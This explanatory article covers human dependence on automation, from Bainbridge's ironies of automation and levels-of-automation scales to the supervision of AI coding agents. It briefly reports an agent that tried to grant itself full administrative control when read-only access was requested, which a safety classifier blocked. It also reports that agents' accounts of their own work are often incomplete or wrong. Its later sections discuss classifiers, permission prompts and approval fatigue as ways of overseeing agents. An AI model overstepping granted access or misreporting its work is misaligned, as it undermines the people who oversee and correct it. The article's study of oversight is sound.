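# Human dependence on computers as autonomy moves into embedded AI components and agent frameworks

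## What it means to depend on a computer system

People, organisations or whole societies depend on computers when they rely on them for some function and can no longer give them up at short notice or without serious difficulty. Psychologists and engineers studied this dependence early on in process plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controllers took over work that operators used to do by hand. The subject has since widened because decisions are also moving into embedded components and agent frameworks. An embedded component is a computing part built into a larger product or process, often unseen by its user. An agent framework is software that lets an AI model plan, use tools, keep memory and act over many steps, alone or with other agents.

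One example is GI Genius, a device used in colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced on 9 April 2021 that it had authorised the device's marketing. *Marketing authorized for first AI device* (2021), a notice from the American College of Physicians, describes it as the first device to use machine learning to help clinicians find lesions during colon cancer screening. It works with many standard video endoscopy systems. When the software detects a possible lesion, it lays a green square over the live picture and plays a short, quiet sound, according to the FDA's release, *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*. The doctor can then look more closely and, according to pharmaphorum's *AI device cleared by FDA to spot lesions during colonoscopy*,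 still decides whether the lesion matters.

Automation is the use of a machine to do something a person used to do. GI Genius automates only part of the searching. The doctor still steers the tube and decides what to remove, so the device has very little autonomy, which is the range of decisions a system makes and acts on without asking a person. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) describes a scale of autonomy that begins with tools that only propose an action for a person to approve. Further up are systems that handle well-defined subtasks or hand back control when they meet the unexpected, and at the top are systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. GI Genius is at the bottom of this scale, while a software agent that works through the night on a company's code is near the top.

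Reliance means using a system's output or action in place of one's own. An endoscopist relies on a polyp-detection device when they search a little less hard because they expect it to mark polyps with a green square. Reliance is not wrong in itself, and it serves the patient if the device finds polyps that a tired doctor would miss. Overreliance means relying on the device more than its actual performance warrants, for instance by passing over a flat lesion because no square appeared.

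People depend on a computer system when they cannot stop relying on it within an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. A breakdown tests whether they can. If a clinic's polyp-detection device breaks down and its doctors still find as many polyps as they did before they had it, the clinic relied on the device without depending on it. If they find fewer, one explanation is deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study of clinicians.

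A trainee who has always searched the bowel with the help of the computer's squares has failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) count both as deskilling. The difference matters because refresher sessions may revive a lapsed skill, whereas a missing one has to be taught from the beginning by somebody who still has it. They also point out that some losses are harmless. Calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, and a programmer who writes worse code alone but better code with an assistant may have made a good trade. They worry far more about losing the capacity to make decisions. The programmer's trade seems to depend on the assistant staying available. Calculators easily meet that condition because they are cheap and work independently of one another, but a single online service used by a million programmers may not.

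### A person, an organisation, a society

The word "dependence" covers three situations that need separate evidence. A person depends on a system when they have lost the skill to work without it. An organisation depends on a system when it has no other way, manual or automatic, to perform the function if the system is unavailable. A society depends on a system when withdrawing it everywhere would do more damage than people are prepared to accept, even if any single user could manage without it.

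Individuals, organisations and societies can each depend on a system when the others do not. Suppose a hospital's endoscopists search well unaided, but the hospital has wired its detection device into the video path so that the picture disappears when the device fails. The hospital depends on the device, though its doctors do not. In another clinic, the doctors may have become worse at searching unaided, yet the clinic can send its patients elsewhere for a week. And if a national screening programme set its staffing and examination intervals by what assisted doctors detect, the country could find the device hard to give up even if every clinic had a spare. The medical studies measure detection rates for individual doctors, so they provide little evidence about hospitals' dependence and almost none about countries'. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still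 going strong at 30?*, assumed that society was already highly dependent on complex technological systems. That is plausible, but evidence about operators' skills cannot establish a claim about society as a whole.

### Being in control

To judge whether people still control a system they depend on, we need to know what control means. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much writing on AI leaves the word undefined. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it comes whatever anyone does. On their account, a person or group in control can set and change goals, has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and has enough capacity to deal with disturbances. The parts of its system must also work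 toward roughly the same goals as the whole.

This definition shifts attention from the machine to its purpose. Suppose a clinic uses a detector to find cancers early. If it can unplug the detector at any moment but then misses polyps it would once have caught, it has lost some control over early cancer detection even though it still controls the detector. No machine has to gain control for this to happen. Under so broad a definition, many ordinary failures count as losses of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for such losses has long existed. A narrower definition is more useful for understanding dependence: people control a function when they can tell that the system is failing, can correct or stop it, and can live with the consequences.

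Formal authority is only part of what people need to stop a system. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects that a button is only a device, and that stopping is an institutional practice that requires someone with the power to order a halt and evidence that justifies it. Even when stopping a machine is simple, people may not do it. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them.

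Perez also had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that passed checking, the system was not stopped. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to do so, while with vehicles, robots and agentic systems, the technical capacity was mostly absent. This distinction is more valuable than the 80 per cent figure, which is a poor guide to how often stopping works because a database of harms will tend to miss cases where somebody stopped a system in time.

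Writers on human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and has both the power and the ability to correct or stop it, make a similar distinction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) warns against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody takes the overseer's actions into account. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes that a person's ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility for it. The driver of an automated car has the authority to take the wheel at any time, but a driver who cannot grasp the situation quickly enough to use that authority is responsible for the car without being able to control it. Institutions have the same problem on a larger scale. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that technical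 means of stopping a system protect little unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use them.

An organisation might have every formal control over a system and still have little real control, because it must live with the consequences of intervening. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an organisation that keeps both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but finds intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether delegation remains reversible in practice. This question connects control to dependence because a dependent organisation has, by definition, lost any acceptable way to return to working without the system.

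### Wiener and Bainbridge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought the difficulty was speed. People act on feedback, so the power to change a machine's course is useless if the information that would prompt the change comes late. He compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. With such a machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory run for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In an earlier book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener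 had already warned against shifting responsibility for a choice on to a machine.

Wiener's supervisor can be competent and still fail. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a slower process that erodes competence. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper mainly about industrial process control, uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

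Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer does not know how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks to which nobody may have given much thought. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, step in or call somebody more experienced.

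Operators need practice to keep the skills for stepping in. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Fine judgement of how much to adjust and when is the first thing to suffer from disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may handle the plant like a beginner. The expert then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall only what they use often, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace it.

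Automation also leaves operators with less short-term knowledge of the state of the process. Bainbridge observes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller has had no time to do this. Something has probably gone wrong by then, and the plant needs unusual actions. The operator therefore ought to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation has made the opposite likely.

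Having an operator monitor the computer does not remove the dependence. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task".

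Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She offered no data for it. If the concern is right, a system's early safety record makes it look safer than it would be with later operators. The record of the first ten years includes the contribution of people who learned the work by hand, without showing how large that contribution was. The same reasoning leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

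The argument has limits, several of which she stated herself. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Operators may also protect their own skills. At one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. GI Genius fits her account only in part, because the endoscopist still handles the instrument all day. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply her idea to her own discipline. They argue that its standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can also increase the problems they are meant to reduce.

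In his essay *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's 1983 paper to people who supervise AI agents. He expects experts who only oversee agents to become beginners again, and he thinks the decline has not shown yet because they did the work themselves until recently. He argues by analogy and gives no measurements. He mentions the objection that agents may improve until nobody needs to supervise them, but he doubts it. Bainbridge's reasoning would no longer apply at that point. It applies when a system is good enough to take away people's practice but still fails often enough, or badly enough, to need them.

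### From automation to loss of control

Together, these arguments suggest a causal chain. Functions pass from people to embedded components and agents. The people who used to perform them become supervisors, and they supervise poorly because so little happens. Their skills fade and newcomers never form them, which makes takeover, the passage of control from a machine back to a person, harder. Organisations stop paying for fallbacks they seldom use. Many organisations come to share one component, which exposes them to common-cause failure, the simultaneous failure of several systems because they share a part or a flaw. Eventually, switching a system off does more harm than tolerating its faults, so people still have the authority to switch it off but can't practically use it. Some writers call this condition gradual disempowerment when it applies to humanity as a whole.

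Evidence for one link in this chain does not automatically support the whole chain, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue about pathways to catastrophic risks from AI. An assistant may teach its users rather than weaken their skills. Simulator practice may preserve the skills people need to take over from a system, and a hospital may buy from two suppliers or keep a manual routine that works. The links can also occur in a different order. For example, a firm can discard its fallback while its employees still have all their skills. Dependence also may not lead to loss of control. Even if switching a system off would do too much harm, the system may continue to serve the goals people set for it. They would then depend on it without having lost control, as Chin and colleagues use the term.

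## How decisions move into embedded components and agent frameworks

Anyone who controls a process, such as driving a car or examining a bowel, senses what is happening, interprets it, decides what to do, acts, and then senses the result. Designers seldom hand this whole loop to a machine at once. GI Genius, the polyp detector, took over only some of the interpreting. If a later version also recommended which lesions to leave alone, part of the deciding would move into the device, though the examination would look much the same to the patient.

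### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes such partial handovers using four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a machine may do nearly all the analysis but carry out no actions. In the first stage, a machine at a low level only points a sensor. At a higher level it highlights what seems important, and at a still higher level it filters the data, so the operator never sees some of it.

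They described action selection with a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only when its program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the person.

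An operator's inattention blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

The three researchers wanted designers to use the model to decide what to automate and how far. Designers were to consider first how automation would affect the workload, awareness and skill of the people who remain, among other effects on them, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Critics object to ranking automation on a single scale because this implies that machines can do more only if people control less. An air traffic display that merges data from several radars automates a lot of analysis, yet it may help the controller manage the traffic better. In 2000, Sheridan himself expressed concern that people took the published levels more seriously than he had expected.

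The car industry has its own scale, the SAE J3016 standard, which sorts driving automation into six levels by how the driver and the car divide the driving. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may sound a warning or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving under conditions that its manufacturer specifies, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop, but it still works only under specified conditions, a limit that level 5 removes.

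These levels describe how the driver and the car divide responsibility. They don't measure how well the car drives. A level 2 car may steer well for months, and a driver who stops watching the road as a result is treating it as a level 3 car, although the manufacturer hasn't changed it. The standard records how much the designer intended drivers to rely on the car, which may differ from how much they come to rely on it.

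### Assistants, monitors and controllers

Computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on checking software and hardware for errors, divided AI systems into assistants, monitors and controllers in his lecture *AI* (2023). An assistant interacts with a user to provide a service, such as answering questions. A monitor watches another system and detects or predicts critical situations, as GI Genius does with colonoscopy video. A controller acts directly on a system to keep its behaviour within requirements, as the autopilot of a self-driving car does. Sifakis expected monitors and controllers to matter far more than assistants in future products, although most public attention in 2023 went to chatbots.

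A controller can still be very simple. Sifakis compares a thermostat, which reads one number and switches the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 22, with a self-driving car, which must interpret a moving scene and pursue several objectives that may conflict. Between them he places an automated shuttle, a chess robot and a football robot. The chess robot plans ahead, but its board is static and its objectives are fixed, whereas the football robot has to deal with changes in both the pitch and its objectives.

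*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) explains what a self-driving car needs that a thermostat lacks by dividing an autonomous agent into five functions. As the car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian beside it, perception picks out the pedestrian, the traffic light and the other vehicles from the sensor data. Reflection builds a model of the scene from these objects, with their positions and speeds, and keeps it up to date. Goal management selects goals that are compatible in that situation, such as avoiding a collision, keeping the passenger comfortable and reaching the destination. Planning works out the braking and steering commands that serve those goals. Knowledge management maintains a store of facts, such as the top speed of a type of car, and can add new concepts and even new goals.

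Parasuraman and colleagues' third stage, selecting an action, covers both goal management and planning. Separating the two helps identify which decisions people control, because a passenger may be content to let the car decide how to brake but not whether comfort should outweigh caution. In the 2023 architecture, designers fix most of the goals in advance and the agent chooses among them while running.

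The agent repeats its cycle about every tenth of a second when driving, and a long journey may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. People can't approve ten decisions a second, so they can influence the agent only by setting its goals and limits beforehand or by interrupting it. Sifakis and Harel reserve the word "autonomous" for systems of this kind, which pursue their goals without human intervention while adapting to changes. Thermostats and lifts also run without human intervention, but Sifakis and Harel call them merely automated because they need none of the five functions.

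### The embedded route

Manufacturers often introduce a learned component, meaning one trained on data, at the perception stage. Sifakis and Harel consider neural networks the best current technology for perception. In the hybrid design they favour, the network's output feeds a decision module that engineers build from explicit models and can analyse. Some companies have instead built end-to-end systems, in which learned networks turn camera images into steering and braking commands. After a collision with a pedestrian, engineers examining a hybrid car can check first whether it detected the pedestrian, then whether it braked correctly. An end-to-end system has fewer points where they can inspect its behaviour or install an independent check.

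Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software will never enter a dangerous state, by reasoning about a model of the program. Sifakis argued in 2023 that nobody could do this for neural networks of realistic size. That leaves testing, which can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none.

An embedded component may change after it is sold. Sifakis and Harel point out that carmakers can modify safety-critical software by over-the-air updates, contrary to standard engineering practice. Safety standards call for manufacturers to establish trustworthiness at design time, and Sifakis doubts that this is possible for a product with no final version. Owners learn from experience when their car brakes late or misreads a junction, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

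Sifakis also complains that US authorities let makers of autonomous cars and medical devices certify themselves. That claim is too broad for medical devices, since GI Genius needed FDA authorisation before its makers could market it.

Few people who drive a car or wear an insulin pump think they are operating a computer. The HiPEAC Vision reports, a European research network's view of where computing is heading, describe computers as disappearing from view. Users who do not know that a component exists are unlikely to practise doing without it.

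Keeping a safe distance from the car in front is an example of a function in which the human share shrinks. The table shows how that share changes with typical equipment.

| Equipment | What the car does about the gap | Decisions left to the person in the car |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Nothing | Three, made continually: how large a gap to keep, whether it is closing, how hard to brake |
| Collision warning (level 0) | Sounds an alarm when the gap closes fast | The same three |
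| Adaptive cruise control (level 1) | Measures the gap and adjusts the speed | Three, made occasionally: whether to switch it on, which gap to set, when to override it |
| Conditional automation (level 3) | Does all the driving under specified conditions | Two: whether to switch it on, how to respond to a request to take over |
| Driverless taxi (level 4) | Does all the driving and can stop safely by itself | One: whether to get in |

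At first, a driver with cruise control makes about as many kinds of decision as a driver without it, but makes them a few times per journey instead of every few seconds. By level 4, someone at the manufacturer or taxi company has chosen the gap to the car ahead for the whole fleet, and can change it in every car with one update. The decision has moved from thousands of drivers to a few engineers, as well as from people to a machine.

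### The framework route

An agent framework adds parts around a general-purpose model to widen the range of decisions it can make. A language model alone only turns text into more text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents.

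An agent framework runs a loop in which the model requests a tool, the framework carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model makes its next request. Memory, usually stored notes and files, carries information from one stretch of work to the next. Permissions determine which requests go ahead without a person's approval. Many frameworks also let one agent start others and give each part of the job, so the person who set the task may never see the instructions that most of the agents receive.

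Permissions can be much wider than they look. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users can write rules that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Only 5 per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent to allowing every command, because a Python program can do nearly anything that a shell command can.

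Suppose a programmer wants to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page, and the fix takes forty actions, such as opening files, editing them and running tests. With a chatbot that only suggests code, the programmer performs all forty actions and makes every decision. With an agent that asks before each action, the programmer decides what to request, whether to approve each action, and whether to release the result, which comes to about forty-two decisions. If the agent no longer has to ask, the programmer decides only what to request and whether to release the result. If a lead agent picks faults from a list of customer complaints, hands them to other agents and releases whatever passes the tests, no person decides anything about this particular fault, though someone decided, perhaps months earlier, to set up the arrangement.

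Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many approve them by reflex. The company has therefore moved most of these decisions to software. On 14 August 2026, it began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

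The classifier is itself an embedded component, and its judgements can be important. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier stopped it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that it is better than constant requests for approval but notes that it let through 11 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

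Individual users might not choose how much they delegate. Administrators can set the default for an entire organisation, as Garner Health did for all 550 employees. At Nuro, agents work overnight to improve scores on research measures and present finished code changes by morning. The engineers still decide whether to accept the changes, but they don't decide on the steps that produced them.

### A supplier's part with another supplier's model inside

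The two routes meet when a manufacturer builds an agent into a product. For example, a hospital might buy an appointment system whose vendor uses another firm's agent to read referral letters. That firm sends the letters through a cloud provider to a third company's model. The hospital's contract names only the vendor, and its staff see referrals already marked "urgent" or "routine". If the model's owner replaces the model, the markings may change even though the hospital has installed nothing new. If the owner withdraws it, the hospital may discover a dependence it had no chance to plan for.

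The model's owner also has limited information about how the model is used. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows little about the agents that customers build on its models. It cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same task or see whether a person later reviews the output. Neither the hospital nor the model's owner knows that the model is sorting the hospital's patients. A vendor between them could tell both, but may regard its choice of supplier as a trade secret.

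Buying from two vendors may not help either. Companies can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic, so two products with different names and hosts may rely on the same model and fail together.

### How far the shift had gone by late 2026

Agents can now complete long tasks, at least in software. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability as a "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent runs unattended.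 Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR estimates the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, added to its chart in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, added that December, at nearly five hours. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling about every four months, and the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s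 time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

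Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some apparently finished assignments contained mistakes that took people substantial work to correct.

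Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates how long a task can be for an AI agent to succeed at it 80% of the time. Using company data, he gets about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long, partly because METR times people who are new to a task, while the companies' researchers know their own projects well. Even so, an agent that fails half the time may save a lot of labour but still needs someone to find its failures, so a manager deciding whether a team can stop checking an agent's work should give more weight to Naam's estimates than to METR's.

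What agents can do also differs from what people let them do. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Users may have come to trust the program more. They may instead have wanted automatic approval from the start but needed time to find the setting, since the program asked for approval by default at the time. People who dislike delegating may also have stopped using the tool before they reached 750 sessions.

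The experienced users were still paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. On the ten-level scale, they had moved from approving actions in advance to vetoing them in progress. The agent also handed decisions back to users by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

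Most of this unattended work was brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly as many new users arrived. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic examined nearly a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of them, ranging from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying records by hand.

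Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. In other calls, agents booked restaurants, watched inboxes for urgent messages, sent meeting reminders and traded cryptocurrency, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. These uses may grow quickly now that Anthropic is extending auto mode beyond programmers. In October 2026 it announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would start in auto mode on individual and team plans.

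All these figures measure reliance. Measuring dependence would require taking the agents away and observing what happened. The question is pressing because use is heavy. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. OpenAI came closer to an answer when it asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30 per cent of computing power and 40 per cent of staff. These answers show how much the researchers valued a convenience they still had, but nobody tested whether they could do the work without it.

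## Why people supervise reliable automation poorly

People who hand a task to a machine usually still have to watch it. The driver of a level 2 car watches the road, and a programmer reads what an agent proposes to do. People do this badly, and often do it worse as the machine gets better, even though watching looks easier than the work it replaced.

### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

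Supervising automation requires vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare signal. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of an operator waiting for the pointer on a temperature gauge to swing too far. After monitoring for a long time, operators tend to miss such events. If the pointer strays once a month, the operator checks it thousands of times and finds nothing wrong, and on nearly every day a careless check has the same result as a careful one.

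Monitoring automation is also tiring. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Willems and Heiney (2002) cite experiments in which sustained monitoring caused considerable fatigue and people rated its workload as high. Airline pilots complained that cockpit automation made them scan their instruments constantly. A company that cuts staff because its operators only monitor the system may therefore overload those who remain.

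Complacency is a different failing, in which a supervisor trusts a machine too much and checks it less than its remaining faults justify. It is hard to distinguish from good sense, because checking less often is reasonable after ten thousand correct results. According to Kaber and Endsley, complacency usually occurs with highly reliable automation. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They had not checked the settings themselves, and the automatic warning they relied on failed. All but one of the people on board died.

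Even a supervisor who looks carefully can suffer from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a controller's software reports no conflict between two aircraft while the radar suggests one. Willems and Heiney warn that the controller may accept the software's answer and discount the radar. A rest break might restore vigilance but would do little for this controller, who saw the evidence and trusted the software. After frequent false alarms, people make the opposite error and learn to ignore warnings they have noticed.

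### The out-of-the-loop experiment

As Bainbridge observed, supervisors also understand less of what is going on than people who do the work. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, grasping what it means and projecting what will happen next. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine gradually failed. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

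In the classic experiment on this out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend decisions. They varied how much control participants kept over the decisions, then made the system fail and measured how long participants took to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. According to Willems and Heiney's summary, people working with lower levels of automation stayed more aware and were better able to do the task by hand.

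Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Working out a route requires a person to consider where they are and what lies ahead, but they can approve a route without forming that picture. If this explanation is right, telling supervisors to concentrate harder won't be enough. The experiment also separates loss of awareness from deskilling, since a laboratory session is too short for much skill to fade.

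Kaber and Endsley then looked for levels of automation that would avoid the problem. Thirty university students tried to eliminate coloured boxes drifting across a screen before they reached the centre. The students could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. At each of ten levels of automation, the computer took a different share of monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the student had to take control three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and questioned the student about the situation.

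Students let the most boxes through when they worked entirely by hand, so automation helped. It helped most when the computer only carried out the students' decisions. When the computer also helped generate strategies, students dealt with fewer boxes.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also used thirty participants and the same levels of automation, so the two papers may well report a single experiment. People recovered from failures better at levels that had kept them involved in carrying out decisions. They recovered more slowly at levels where they could queue targets in advance, perhaps because they were thinking well ahead of what was on the screen. However, awareness was better and workload lower at some of the higher levels, so more automation does not always mean less awareness. *Human Performance Consequences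 of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results of the few systematic studies as "somewhat mixed".

Professionals show a similar pattern. Willems and Heiney had sixteen certified air traffic controllers handle light and heavy simulated traffic. The controllers used paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. On the whole, their awareness of the situation fell as automation increased. Yet where expert observers' ratings of performance differed, they were higher with more automation. The controllers had never used the tool before, which may account for some of the lost awareness. Even so, the ratings suggest that people can perform well with a weaker understanding of the situation while the tool is working.

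### Supervising an agent

A supervisor can watch a scene through a windscreen or on a radar display, but supervising an agent means reading a large amount of text, including its reasoning, plans, requests to use tools, results and messages to other agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, cites a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, so a user who checked everything might save no time by asking the agents.

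Following an agent's work as it happens is even harder, because the plan can change while the user is reading about it. Users can ask the agent to explain what it did, but Passi and Singh point out that these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Agent frameworks reduce how much people have to read by asking for permission at individual steps, but this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An unanswered prompt blocks the action, but approving out of habit removes that protection. The 97 per cent acceptance rate in Claude Code does not prove that its users have approval fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99 per cent of requests if 99 per cent were safe. To measure attention, somebody has to plant dangerous requests and count how many people refuse them.

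In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

These figures probably exaggerate how careless programmers are in their own work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing the prompts. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is more convincing, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through fifty prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

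Users pay more attention to some questions than to others. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan comes once and is about what the user wants, while a permission request may be the sixtieth that day and involve a command the user barely knows. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, because people may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one.

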